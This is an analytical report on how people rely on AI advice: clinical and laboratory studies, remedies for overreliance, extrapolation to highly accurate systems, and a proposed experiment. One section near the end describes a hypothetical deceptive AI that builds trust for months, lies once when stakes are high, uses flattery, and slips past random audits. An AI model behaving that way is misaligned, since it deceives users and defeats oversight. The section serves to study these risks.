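In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool in daily use at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool ran on GPT-4o and checked a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan during the visit. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The study, by staff at Penda and OpenAI with a Nairobi County official, covered 39,849 visits, some to clinicians who had the tool and some to clinicians who did not.

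Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records for mistakes. They found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies that clinicians without the tool made such an error in roughly a third of visits. An error rate that high gives an advisor more room to help. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

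This is good evidence that the tool improved the recorded decisions, but the error rates are little help in measuring overreliance. For any error left in a record, the AI may have missed it, flagged it and been ignored, or suggested it. The reviewing physicians worked from the notes and had not examined the patients, so they might have missed a plausible misdiagnosis that the clinician and the AI agreed on. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the records, it found larger reductions in errors than the physicians did, 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment, possibly because a model from the same company shares some of GPT-4o's standards and misses some of the same errors.

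Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's safety reports in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm. That is reassuring about obvious disasters, but clinicians can't report wrong advice they don't recognise as wrong. Penda had also audited 100 visits with an earlier version of the tool, and its reviewers found nothing harmful in the 99 they could rate. If 3% of visits had a harmful output, an audit of that size would still find none about one time in twenty. Penda handles at least 1,000 visits a day, so a 3% rate would mean at least 30 patients a day.

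To measure missed errors directly, a clinic could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's output. The sample would have to include visits with a green mark, because a wrong green mark would otherwise go unnoticed. This would be expensive, and the second clinician would sometimes be wrong too, but the clinic could estimate how often clinicians and the AI miss the same thing.

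### Whether the person or the AI is better alone

AI made the consultants less accurate and the physicians more accurate, partly because the consultants were better than GPT-4 at their task while the physicians were worse than Llama-4 Scout at theirs. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined this difference in ability across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

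| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both only where people alone did better than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

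Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments using an AI with 73% accuracy for several tasks. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why people using it did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews but better on birds.

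The gains and losses in the earlier break-even calculation also show what each group must have done. With *h* and *a* again as the accuracy of the person and the AI alone, *s* and *w* as the rates of switching to right and wrong advice, and independent errors:

accuracy with AI = *h* + *s* × *a*(1 − *h*) − *w* × (1 − *a*)*h*

For the hotel reviews, people who switched to the AI's answer 78% of the time, whether it was right or wrong, would reach 69% accuracy, so the result can be explained without any ability to tell right advice from wrong. For the birds, switching regardless of whether the advice was right would have lowered accuracy below 81%. To reach 90%, people must have rejected at least 78% of the wrong advice, even if they accepted every useful correction. This supports the idea that they knew when to trust the AI, although their errors and the AI's were probably not fully independent.

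When people using an AI do worse than the AI would alone, the shortfall reflects underreliance, though it can be mistaken for overreliance. People judging hotel reviews would have reached 73% accuracy by copying the AI every time, so in this calculation they fell short because they accepted too little advice. After seeing the advice, the physicians were right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, which left them about 5 points below the model's own accuracy. Wrong advice also misled them in some cases, but those errors don't add to the gap because the model was wrong there too.

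Most of those 106 experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse experiments that used generative AI, excluding those that only simulated it. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

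The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments reported how well the AI did alone. The other results show whether AI helped the participants, but not whether they would have done better by accepting everything it suggested.

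## Whether remedies tested on a faulty advisor help with an accurate one

Many experiments compare remedies for overreliance, such as attaching a warning to the advisor's answers, adding explanations, marking a model's low-confidence words, or making people answer before they see the advice. Researchers usually call a remedy successful if people then accept fewer wrong answers. But people can do that by rejecting more advice overall, including correct advice, which helps when the advisor is often wrong and hurts when it is usually right. A remedy that works in an experiment with an inaccurate advisor may therefore leave people with an accurate one worse off than no remedy would.

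### The net gain from a remedy

With *a* as the advisor's accuracy, a remedy changes the share of questions people get right by:

net gain = (1 − *a*) × rise in the share of wrong advice rejected − *a* × rise in the share of correct advice rejected

The formula assumes that people who reject wrong advice give the right answer. This is true of yes/no questions, but with more options they may swap one wrong answer for another, which makes the gain smaller. The loss stays the same, because anyone who rejects correct advice ends up wrong.

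The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* meets this assumption. Participants chose between two answers, and three independent car experts had determined which was correct. The simplest interface showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed one added a verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts.

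| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% | +9.6 points |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% | −8.4 points |

The plain interface leads to less overreliance, but switching to the detailed one changes people's accuracy by 9.6 × *a* − 8.4 × (1 − *a*) points, where *a* is the advisor's accuracy. The change is positive when *a* exceeds 8.4 / 18.0, or about 47%. At the experiment's advisor accuracy of 75%, people gain 5.1 points. If they behaved the same way with a 95% accurate advisor, they would gain 8.7 points.

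The 47% break-even accuracy is a rough estimate. Each interface had 60 users, who saw 240 wrong verdicts between them, so the 8.4-point fall has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points. If the true fall were 17 points, the break-even accuracy would be 64%. If there were no fall, the detailed interface would be better at any accuracy. The detailed interface would therefore be better in both cases for an advisor that is right 95% of the time, which is well above 64%.

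The formula also weights all mistakes equally. At 95% accuracy, the plain interface would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were about 22 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be true of some medical decisions, but probably not of decisions about used cars.

Adding separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.9 points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6.1, so it helps overall when the advisor is more than 55% accurate. Adding explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.7 points and lowered rejection of wrong advice by 2.3, so it helps overall above 33% accuracy.

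### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is a remedy that interrupts people so that they think about a question instead of accepting the answer automatically. An early test shows that it can greatly reduce overreliance and still leave people no better off. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked the ingredient and suggested replacing another one on the plate.

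Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The results for these three requirements did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who chose its ingredient from 64% to 48%, and raised the share who chose the right one from 8% to 27%. People chose from about ten ingredients, so rejecting the advice did not guarantee a right answer. But most of the people who stopped following the AI seem to have found the right ingredient, probably because they could see it on the plate once they looked.

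Over all the questions, however, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Buçinca and colleagues do not report how people responded to correct advice, but these figures allow an estimate:

share right when the AI was right = (share right overall − 0.25 × share right when the AI was wrong) / 0.75

This gives 72% without forcing and 67% with it, so underreliance rose from about 28% to 33%. Forcing gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lost 5 points on the rest. At these rates, it helps overall only if the AI's accuracy is below 19 / 24, or 79%. With an AI that is 95% accurate, people would lose about 4 points overall.

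The 5-point loss is uncertain, since chance could easily produce a difference of that size. If the true loss were only 1 point, forcing would help with advisors that are up to 95% accurate. The experiment is good evidence that forcing reduced overreliance, but it doesn't show whether forcing would help people who use an accurate system.

Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing remedies failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the meal experiment, overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the other participants, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance.

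*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer pieces of work. For each of five writing tasks, 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft by GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to put an error in three of the five, so its accuracy was in effect 40%. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some about neither.

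Overreliance was lowest among participants who considered assumptions and highest among those who considered changed steps. But no form of questioning differed significantly from no questions in overreliance or underreliance. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the odds of judging the work correctly were 55% lower with questions about assumptions than with none. The two analyses conflict, so they give little support to the paper's recommendation of questions about assumptions, even for an AI that is usually wrong.

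### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies on two difficult five-option logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The 400 participants first answered alone and were right 36% of the time. They then saw GPT-4o advice that the researchers had made correct or wrong with equal probability, and answered again.

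A control group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". The researchers highlighted the words that the model had assigned a low probability for a third group. The last group read an argument for an answer that the model never stated, so they had to work out which option it supported.

Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so even the control group had received one of the forcing remedies from the meal experiment. The other remedies might have a larger effect on people who ask an AI before thinking about the question.

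The first two columns of figures below cover cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last three are estimates of how many questions people would get right with advisors of different accuracy. These use the earlier formula for accuracy with AI and assume that, when the advice is wrong, people are as likely to give up a right first answer as a wrong one.

| | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Estimated share right, 25% accurate advisor | 50% accurate | 95% accurate |
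|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34% | 56% | 31% | 47% | 75% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 35% | 51% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 48% | 38% | 34% | 46% | 67% |
| Implied answer | 42% | 37% | 35% | 48% | 71% |

When the advisor is 50% accurate, the estimates average 48%, close to the 46% that participants actually achieved. Every remedy is better than none when the advisor is poor. Highlighting and implied answers reduced overreliance the most, but they are worse than no remedy when the advisor is accurate. Highlighting stops helping when the advisor's accuracy reaches about 42%, and implied answers stop helping at about 57%.

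These break-even points depend on small samples of about 100 people per group, who answered two questions each. Chance could explain every difference between the groups in how often they rejected correct advice. Bo and colleagues also found no significant difference in final accuracy between any remedy and the control group. The estimates for the accurate advisor therefore justify testing these remedies again but don't prove that they do harm.

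The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly raised the ratio of correct to wrong advice accepted. This is surprising, because the same disclaimer appeared under every answer, so it could not show which answers were wrong and could work only by prompting people to check. It did not clearly improve the ratio in a second task, in which the same participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Because three remedies were tested on two tasks, the one significant improvement may be due to chance.

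Blanchard and colleagues also describe general warnings as having the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail worked better, perhaps because they gave people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

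### Better judgement or less acceptance

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the remedies that improve appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that have no effect. Their list does not include how accurate the tested advisors were. This omission matters less for a remedy that helps people tell right advice from wrong than for one that only changes how much advice they accept.

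*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers a way to separate these effects. It compares participants with an imaginary person who accepts advice as often as they do, but always in the cases where the advisor is most likely to be right. If this person still falls short of the best possible result, the cause is accepting too much or too little advice. If participants do worse than this person, they accepted the wrong pieces of advice, which is called poor discrimination.

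For yes/no questions, Schoeffer and colleagues give the accuracy to expect from people who accept a share *A* of the advice and have no ability to discriminate:

expected accuracy = *A* × *a* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *a*)

When the advisor is right more than half the time, the accuracy predicted by the formula increases with *A*, so people can improve just by accepting more advice. In the used-car experiment, people accepted 64.9% of the advice with the plain interface and 74.1% with the detailed one. The formula predicts that this change alone would raise accuracy by 4.6 points. Accuracy actually rose by 5.1 points, so the detailed interface helped almost entirely by getting people to accept more advice.

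The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong advice supports the same conclusion, since it was 12 points with the plain interface and 13 with the detailed one. The implied answers in the LSAT experiment, by contrast, widened the gap from 10 points to 21, which suggests that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong. But people shown implied answers also rejected more correct advice, so they would do worse than people given plain advice if the advisor were 95% accurate. A remedy is sure to help at every level of accuracy only if it reduces one kind of error without increasing the other.

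Some remedies seem to meet this standard. Payment and feedback together met it in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Payment alone also helped in the film experiments, but the advice there was correct too rarely to show whether people would also have rejected good advice.

Citing sources is another possible remedy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers and increased it on correct ones. Sources make an answer easier to check only if they are relevant and the reader can judge them. The dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when they thought a cited text supported the model's wrong one.

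Explanations help under similar conditions. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For instance, people can check a proposed route on a map faster than they can plan one, but an explanation of why a car is overpriced may not save them any work. If they don't do that work, a fluent explanation may only make the answer more convincing.

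### Remedies when errors are rare

Most remedies burden people on every question, whether or not the advisor is wrong. Suppose a 30-second wait lowers overreliance by 16 percentage points, as forcing did on average in the meal experiment. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, the wait prevents one accepted error in every 25 answers (1 / (0.25 × 0.16)), or about 12 minutes of waiting per error prevented. If the advisor is right 97% of the time, it prevents one in every 208 answers, or an hour and three-quarters of waiting.

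Few people would choose to wait that long. Participants in the meal experiment gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, even though they used them for only about 15 minutes. Warnings take less time, but Bo and colleagues point out that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. If a system with 95% accuracy shows the same disclaimer under every answer, 19 out of 20 disclaimers will appear under a correct one.

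Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The net-gain formula supports this, because the result depends on the advisor's accuracy on the answers that receive the remedy. In estimates from the meal experiment, forcing raises the share of correct decisions by 19 percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the advice is correct. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, forcing people to think about every answer would lead to 38 fewer correct decisions. If the system could flag 100 answers that included 40 of the errors, forcing on those alone would lead to about 5 more correct decisions.

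Selective forcing requires a system that can predict its own mistakes, and it does not address the 10 errors in unflagged answers. It might even make those errors more harmful, since people could assume that unflagged answers are safe. A test of selective forcing would therefore have to measure how often people accept unflagged errors.

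## Applying the results to systems that are usually right

People who cite experiments with faulty advisors often want to know how many mistakes users will accept from a system that is right, say, 97% of the time. The quickest way to estimate this is to keep the measured behaviour fixed and change only the advisor's accuracy. This relies on strong assumptions, but it separates the effect of the advisor making fewer mistakes from the effect of people reacting differently to a better advisor.

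### Changing only the accuracy

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way at every level of accuracy, *a*, then:

share of puzzles solved = 71.0% × *a* + 31.5% × (1 − *a*)

When people consulted the chatbot, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. On the same assumption, they would accept 79.8 × (1 − *a*) wrong answers per 100 consultations.

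| Advisor accuracy | Puzzles solved with the chatbot available | Wrong answers accepted per 100 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.3% | 39.9 |
| 75% | 61.1% | 20.0 |
| 90% | 67.1% | 8.0 |
| 97% | 69.8% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 70.6% | 0.8 |

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, so the chatbot would help once its accuracy passed about 36%. At 97% accuracy, users would accept about one-seventeenth as many wrong answers as they would at 50%.

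The estimate of 2.4 accepted mistakes per 100 consultations can't be much too low, because a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time gives people only 3 wrong answers per 100 to accept. The chatbot's error rate therefore matters more than the exact overreliance rate when estimating the total number of accepted mistakes. The overreliance rate matters more to an organisation that counts on its staff to catch the AI's errors, since they still catch a fifth of the errors if they accept 80%, but none if they accept them all.

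The number of accepted mistakes also depends on how often people consult the chatbot. Participants consulted it on about 53% of the puzzles, which at 97% accuracy would give 1.3 accepted mistakes per 100 puzzles. If they consulted it on every puzzle and copied every answer, they would accept 3 mistakes per 100 puzzles, but they would solve 97% of the puzzles instead of 70%.

Most of the evidence suggests that people accept a larger share of an advisor's errors when the advisor is usually right. Bailey and Scerbo's monitoring results support this, and Jones and colleagues' results do too, but only when participants received feedback. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment received no feedback and probably based their trust on experience with ordinary chatbots, so the 80% of errors they accepted may be close to the share people would accept from an accurate system.

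Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how seeing an AI's record affects people's willingness to use it. Their 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

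Someone who expected the AI to match its past record and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, and doubts about their ability to do so may have lowered their bids. But those doubts should have lowered all three bids in proportion, to something like 27, 21 and 15 cents. So participants responded to accuracy, but less than the record justified. The experiment supports the constant-behaviour assumption only indirectly, because it measured whether participants would use the AI, not whether they would accept its mistakes.

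### Why frontier accuracy is not one number

The 97% figure is a simplification, because a frontier system's accuracy depends on the questions, the settings and whether one correct answer is enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants.

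On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than this because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra would get at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of the questions, and all four right on 97.5%. When it failed once, it nearly always failed again, so a user who checked an answer by asking a second time would usually get the same mistake. Asking another model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant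 in one family of questions about spatial relationships.

Cheaper models and faster settings are less accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on a single try. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 91.7% correctly when it had the most time to reason and 79.3% when it had little. Two people who both say they use "AI" may therefore get advice that differs in accuracy as much as the advice in two different experiments.

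The subject of the question also matters. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging the direction of an arrow, made up 73% of all wrong answers. People who tried an earlier, larger set of the questions were most accurate on those about images and least accurate on mathematical ones, while the models showed the opposite pattern. By contrast, people tended to fail on the same cases as the AI in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. A user who looks at the picture could catch many of the visual errors. However, Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected questions that people find easy and models get wrong, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

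Because of the same selection, 96% to 98% probably understates these models' accuracy on everyday questions of similar difficulty. Accuracy can be far lower on other questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was right on only 38% of the questions where its confidence was lowest.

Long tasks also lower the figure. An AI agent may carry out many steps on its own before anyone sees the result. If it gets each step right 97% of the time and never fixes a mistake, it will complete 20 steps without an error 54% of the time. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, but Kelly and colleagues cite evaluations in which success fell sharply as tasks grew longer. They also cite work by Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy. Almost half of the finished tasks a person reviews may therefore contain an error, even though each step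 is very reliable. For that reviewer, experiments with a 50% accurate advisor may be closer to real use than the 97% accuracy per step suggests.

### What else has to match

Even if an experiment's advisor is exactly as accurate as the real system, the results could be wrong for ordinary users, partly because people choose which questions to ask. For example, an AI that is right on 99% of 900 easy questions and 79% of 100 hard ones is 97% accurate overall. A beginner who asks it everything gets that 97% accuracy, but a specialist who consults it only on the hard questions gets 79%.

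For the results to apply to systems that are usually right, the deliberate errors in the experiments also have to resemble real ones. Kelly and colleagues found that 40% of model failures were near misses, with an answer that was off by one or had a single wrong element. Someone who doesn't check would find a count of five mugs as plausible as the correct count of four. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers in the same way, so it is unclear whether a user could treat these doubts as a sign of error.

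Researchers may worry less about whether errors occur on easy or hard tasks, at least when they study how willing people are to use an AI. Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on simple diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that chance could explain.

Shaw and Nave found that participants who already trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers, with each standard deviation of trust multiplying the odds by about 3.5. Applied to the average rate of 80%, this implies that people one standard deviation below average in trust would follow roughly 53% of wrong answers, and people one standard deviation above it 93%. The real spread is probably somewhat narrower, because the model behind the odds ratio also allows for other differences between individuals. Even so, an experiment on sceptical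 students could greatly underestimate overreliance among enthusiastic office workers.

The advisor's high error rate partly makes up for the low stakes that critics often object to in these experiments. If each mistake costs 60 cents, people who never check a 50% accurate advisor lose an average of 30 cents per answer. They would lose the same amount with a 97% accurate advisor if each mistake cost $10. A laboratory bonus can therefore create the same incentive to check as a larger loss in ordinary use, but only for participants who know that the advisor is wrong half the time. Those who think it is 97% accurate expect to lose only about 2 cents per answer (0.03 × 60 cents), so they have much less reason to check than an office worker who would lose $10 per mistake.

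Experiments and workplaces also differ in how people can check an answer. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside aids, while someone at work can search the web, run the code or ask a colleague. A programmer who runs the code soon learns if it crashes, but a person who asks about a symptom may never learn whether the answer was right. Feedback greatly changed the effect of the advisor's record in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so results for one of these users may not apply to the other.

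Months of use are the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. A person who asks a 97% accurate system ten questions a day will receive about nine wrong answers in a month, more than most participants see in a study with a poor advisor. If the person notices only three of them, the system will seem 99% accurate. Shaw and Nave list their use of a single session as a limitation and ask whether trust grows or shrinks with experience.

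The system may also change in those months. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that social scientists' findings can go out of date when their subject changes quickly, and calls this a problem of "temporal validity". This applies to findings about reliance on AI, because a new model can stop making the errors that people had learned to spot while they go on trusting or distrusting it as they did the old one.

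### What statistics can adjust for

Some of these differences don't require a new experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when researchers may carry a causal effect from one population to another. Their simplest example is a treatment that researchers tested in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can take the results for each age group and weight them by New York's ages:

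P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × P\*(*z*)

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means that researchers assigned the treatment *x*, and *z* is the age group. P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York, and the sum runs over all age groups.

For overreliance, *x* could be a wrong answer from the advisor, *y* the participant's acceptance of it, and *z* the participant's prior trust in AI. Suppose half the participants have low trust and accept 53% of wrong answers, while the other half have high trust and accept 93%. The average acceptance rate in the experiment is then 73%. If 80% of a company's staff have high trust, the estimate for the company is 0.2 × 53% + 0.8 × 93%, or 85%. Researchers can adjust for question difficulty in the same way.

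The adjustment works only for groups that took part. Raees and Papangelis warn that crowd workers may not be representative for complex tasks. If a study of diagnosis included no doctors, the researchers have no results from doctors to weight more heavily.

It also requires that *z* means the same thing in both places. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skills to show how this can fail. If New Yorkers have higher skills only because they learn languages younger, not because they are older, weighting the results by skill would introduce an error. Scores on a trust questionnaire could have the same problem. Two people may both rate their trust at 5 out of 7, one after years with an accurate system and the other after reading an enthusiastic article, and they may react differently to a suspicious answer.

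The problem is harder when the treatment itself changes *z*. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, *z* is a biological marker through which a drug affects a disease. Trust is similar when researchers study the effect of an advisor's accuracy, because using an accurate advisor can raise trust. Weighting by the trust that staff have before they get the system would then give the wrong answer. Researchers would need to know how much staff will trust the system after months of use.

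Even that would be enough only if accuracy affected acceptance solely through trust. Someone who has seen hundreds of correct answers might read the next one less closely while reporting the same trust as before. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such possibilities in a "selection diagram", which links causes to effects with arrows and marks where the two settings may differ. Leaving acceptance unmarked means assuming that people with the same trust, facing the same question, would respond alike whatever the advisor's record. The experiments on monitoring reliable automation make that assumption doubtful, and if it is false, no reweighting can correct the resulting error.

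### When only a new experiment will do

An experiment usually has one kind of advisor, one payment rule and one policy on feedback, so researchers can't learn the effects of these features by comparing its participants. They have to compare experiments, and there may be too few. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, illustrate the problem with trials of small loans in different countries. To predict the effect of the loans in Bosnia, they had trials from six other places, which allow at most five independent comparisons, but their model had nine terms for differences between places. Many combinations of values for those terms would fit the trials equally well but predict different effects in Bosnia.

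Two hypothetical experiments on reliance have the same problem. In one, the advisor is 50% accurate, and participants get no feedback and accept 80% of its wrong answers. In the other, the advisor is 95% accurate, and participants get feedback and accept 70% of its wrong answers. Neither experiment measures how many wrong answers participants would accept from the accurate advisor without feedback.

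If the two effects are additive, greater accuracy and feedback together lower acceptance by 10 points. Greater accuracy might raise acceptance by 10 points while feedback lowers it by 20, or greater accuracy might lower it by 10 while feedback has no effect. Both explanations fit the results, and recruiting another 10,000 people for each experiment would not help to choose between them.

Boyarsky and colleagues' method is to state assumptions and calculate the range of answers they allow. If neither effect is larger than 25 points, acceptance with the accurate advisor and no feedback lies between 55% and 95%. If accuracy also never lowers acceptance, the range narrows to 80% to 95%. Because the narrowing comes entirely from the added assumption, they recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the result.

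The assumption that effects add up can be wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback raised acceptance of wrong advice by 29 points when the advisor had always been right and lowered it by 27 points when the advisor had always been wrong. Boyarsky and colleagues' method can include such interactions, but each one adds an unknown, so the two invented experiments would not give a useful answer without further assumptions. Another experiment, with the accurate advisor and no feedback, would answer the question directly.

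Researchers can therefore adjust existing results for the mix of participants and questions. To estimate the total number of mistakes people accept, they can also adjust for how often the system is wrong. They need new data to learn how people respond after a long run of good advice, or how they respond to a kind of error that no participant has seen.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

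All these calculations concern a system that tries to help and sometimes fails. People also cite overreliance experiments in arguments about AI systems that might mislead their users on purpose. Jones and colleagues mention that this could happen if someone misuses a system, or if its training goes wrong and leaves it with goals that differ from the user's.

An honest system's past accuracy is evidence about its next answer, at least on similar questions. A deceptive system could give accurate answers for months to build trust, then lie once when the user can't check and has a lot to lose. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of harm. If an honest system makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and users accept 80% of the mistakes and lose $10 on each, they lose $240 in total. A deceptive system that tells one lie in 1,000 answers and is otherwise correct is 99.9% accurate, but if accepting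 the lie costs $1,000 and the chance that a user accepts it is 67%, the average loss is $670.

An adversarial advisor is a closer model of a system that is usually right than Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which did not adapt its errors to the person. The adversarial advisor in Jones and colleagues' third experiment first built a perfect record, which feedback confirmed. It then talked 67% of participants out of a correct answer they had felt sure about.

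Jones and colleagues' advisor could still be less dangerous than a system that plans its deception. The researchers assigned it a position on each question, and it sometimes struggled to defend a wrong one coherently. A strategic system could choose to lie only when it had a good argument, and could learn what works on a particular user. Across the experiments, flattery was the persuasive tactic most associated with success. The consent form also told participants that the study involved some deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

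Safeguards for honest mistakes may not work against deception. If a company checks a random 50 of 1,000 answers from the honest system with 30 mistakes, the sample will include one or two of them on average, and the company can estimate the error rate. If a deceptive system lies once in 1,000 answers, the same check has a 5% chance of including the lie. A long series of checks that find nothing wrong might even make staff less careful with the false answer.

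### A study of a 97% accurate advisor

Researchers could test the main assumption behind the estimate of 2.4 accepted mistakes per 100 consultations by comparing people who have used a 97% accurate advisor with people who have used a 50% accurate one.

Participants would answer 100 questions about images and short texts, 20 a day for five days. People typically needed about a minute for each of the visual and spatial questions in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, so a day's questions might take 20 minutes. The advisor's answer would appear with each question, so a control group would show how many questions people get right without advice.

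The 97% accurate advisor would make one error at random among the first 40 questions and another among the next 40. Its third error, at a random point on the last day, would be the test. The 50% accurate advisor would make 49 errors before the same test. All participants would read the same true notice that an AI wrote the answers, that the researchers chose which ones to show and that some are wrong.

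The wrong answers in the test should be ones that a model actually gave. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and incorrectly on others. Each of these questions provides a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model. The researchers could collect 40 of them and give each participant two on the last day, choosing at random which one comes with the wrong answer. They could then compare how participants respond to right and wrong advice on the same questions. Errors that a model makes on every try would need a separate test, with the right answers taken from another model.

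| Advisor's accuracy over 100 questions | Feedback after each answer | Wrong answer in the test | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Yes | Model's own error | 290 |
| 97% | No | Model's own error | 290 |
| 50% | Yes | Model's own error | 290 |
| 50% | No | Model's own error | 290 |
| 97% | Yes | Adversarial argument | 290 |
| No advisor | No | None | 290 |

Groups of 290 are the size calculated earlier for detecting a fall in acceptance from 80% to 70%. The researchers could also detect a difference of about 14 points or more between the effect of feedback with the accurate advisor and its effect with the poor one. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, that difference was 56 points.

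The study needs 1,740 people to finish across its six groups. If a fifth drop out over the five days, the researchers must recruit 2,175. At $15 an hour, paying those who finish would cost about $43,500. Dropout could also bias the comparison, because people who get tired of a poor advisor may leave, and those who remain would be more trusting. The researchers should report how many people leave each group and pay participants most of the money at the end.

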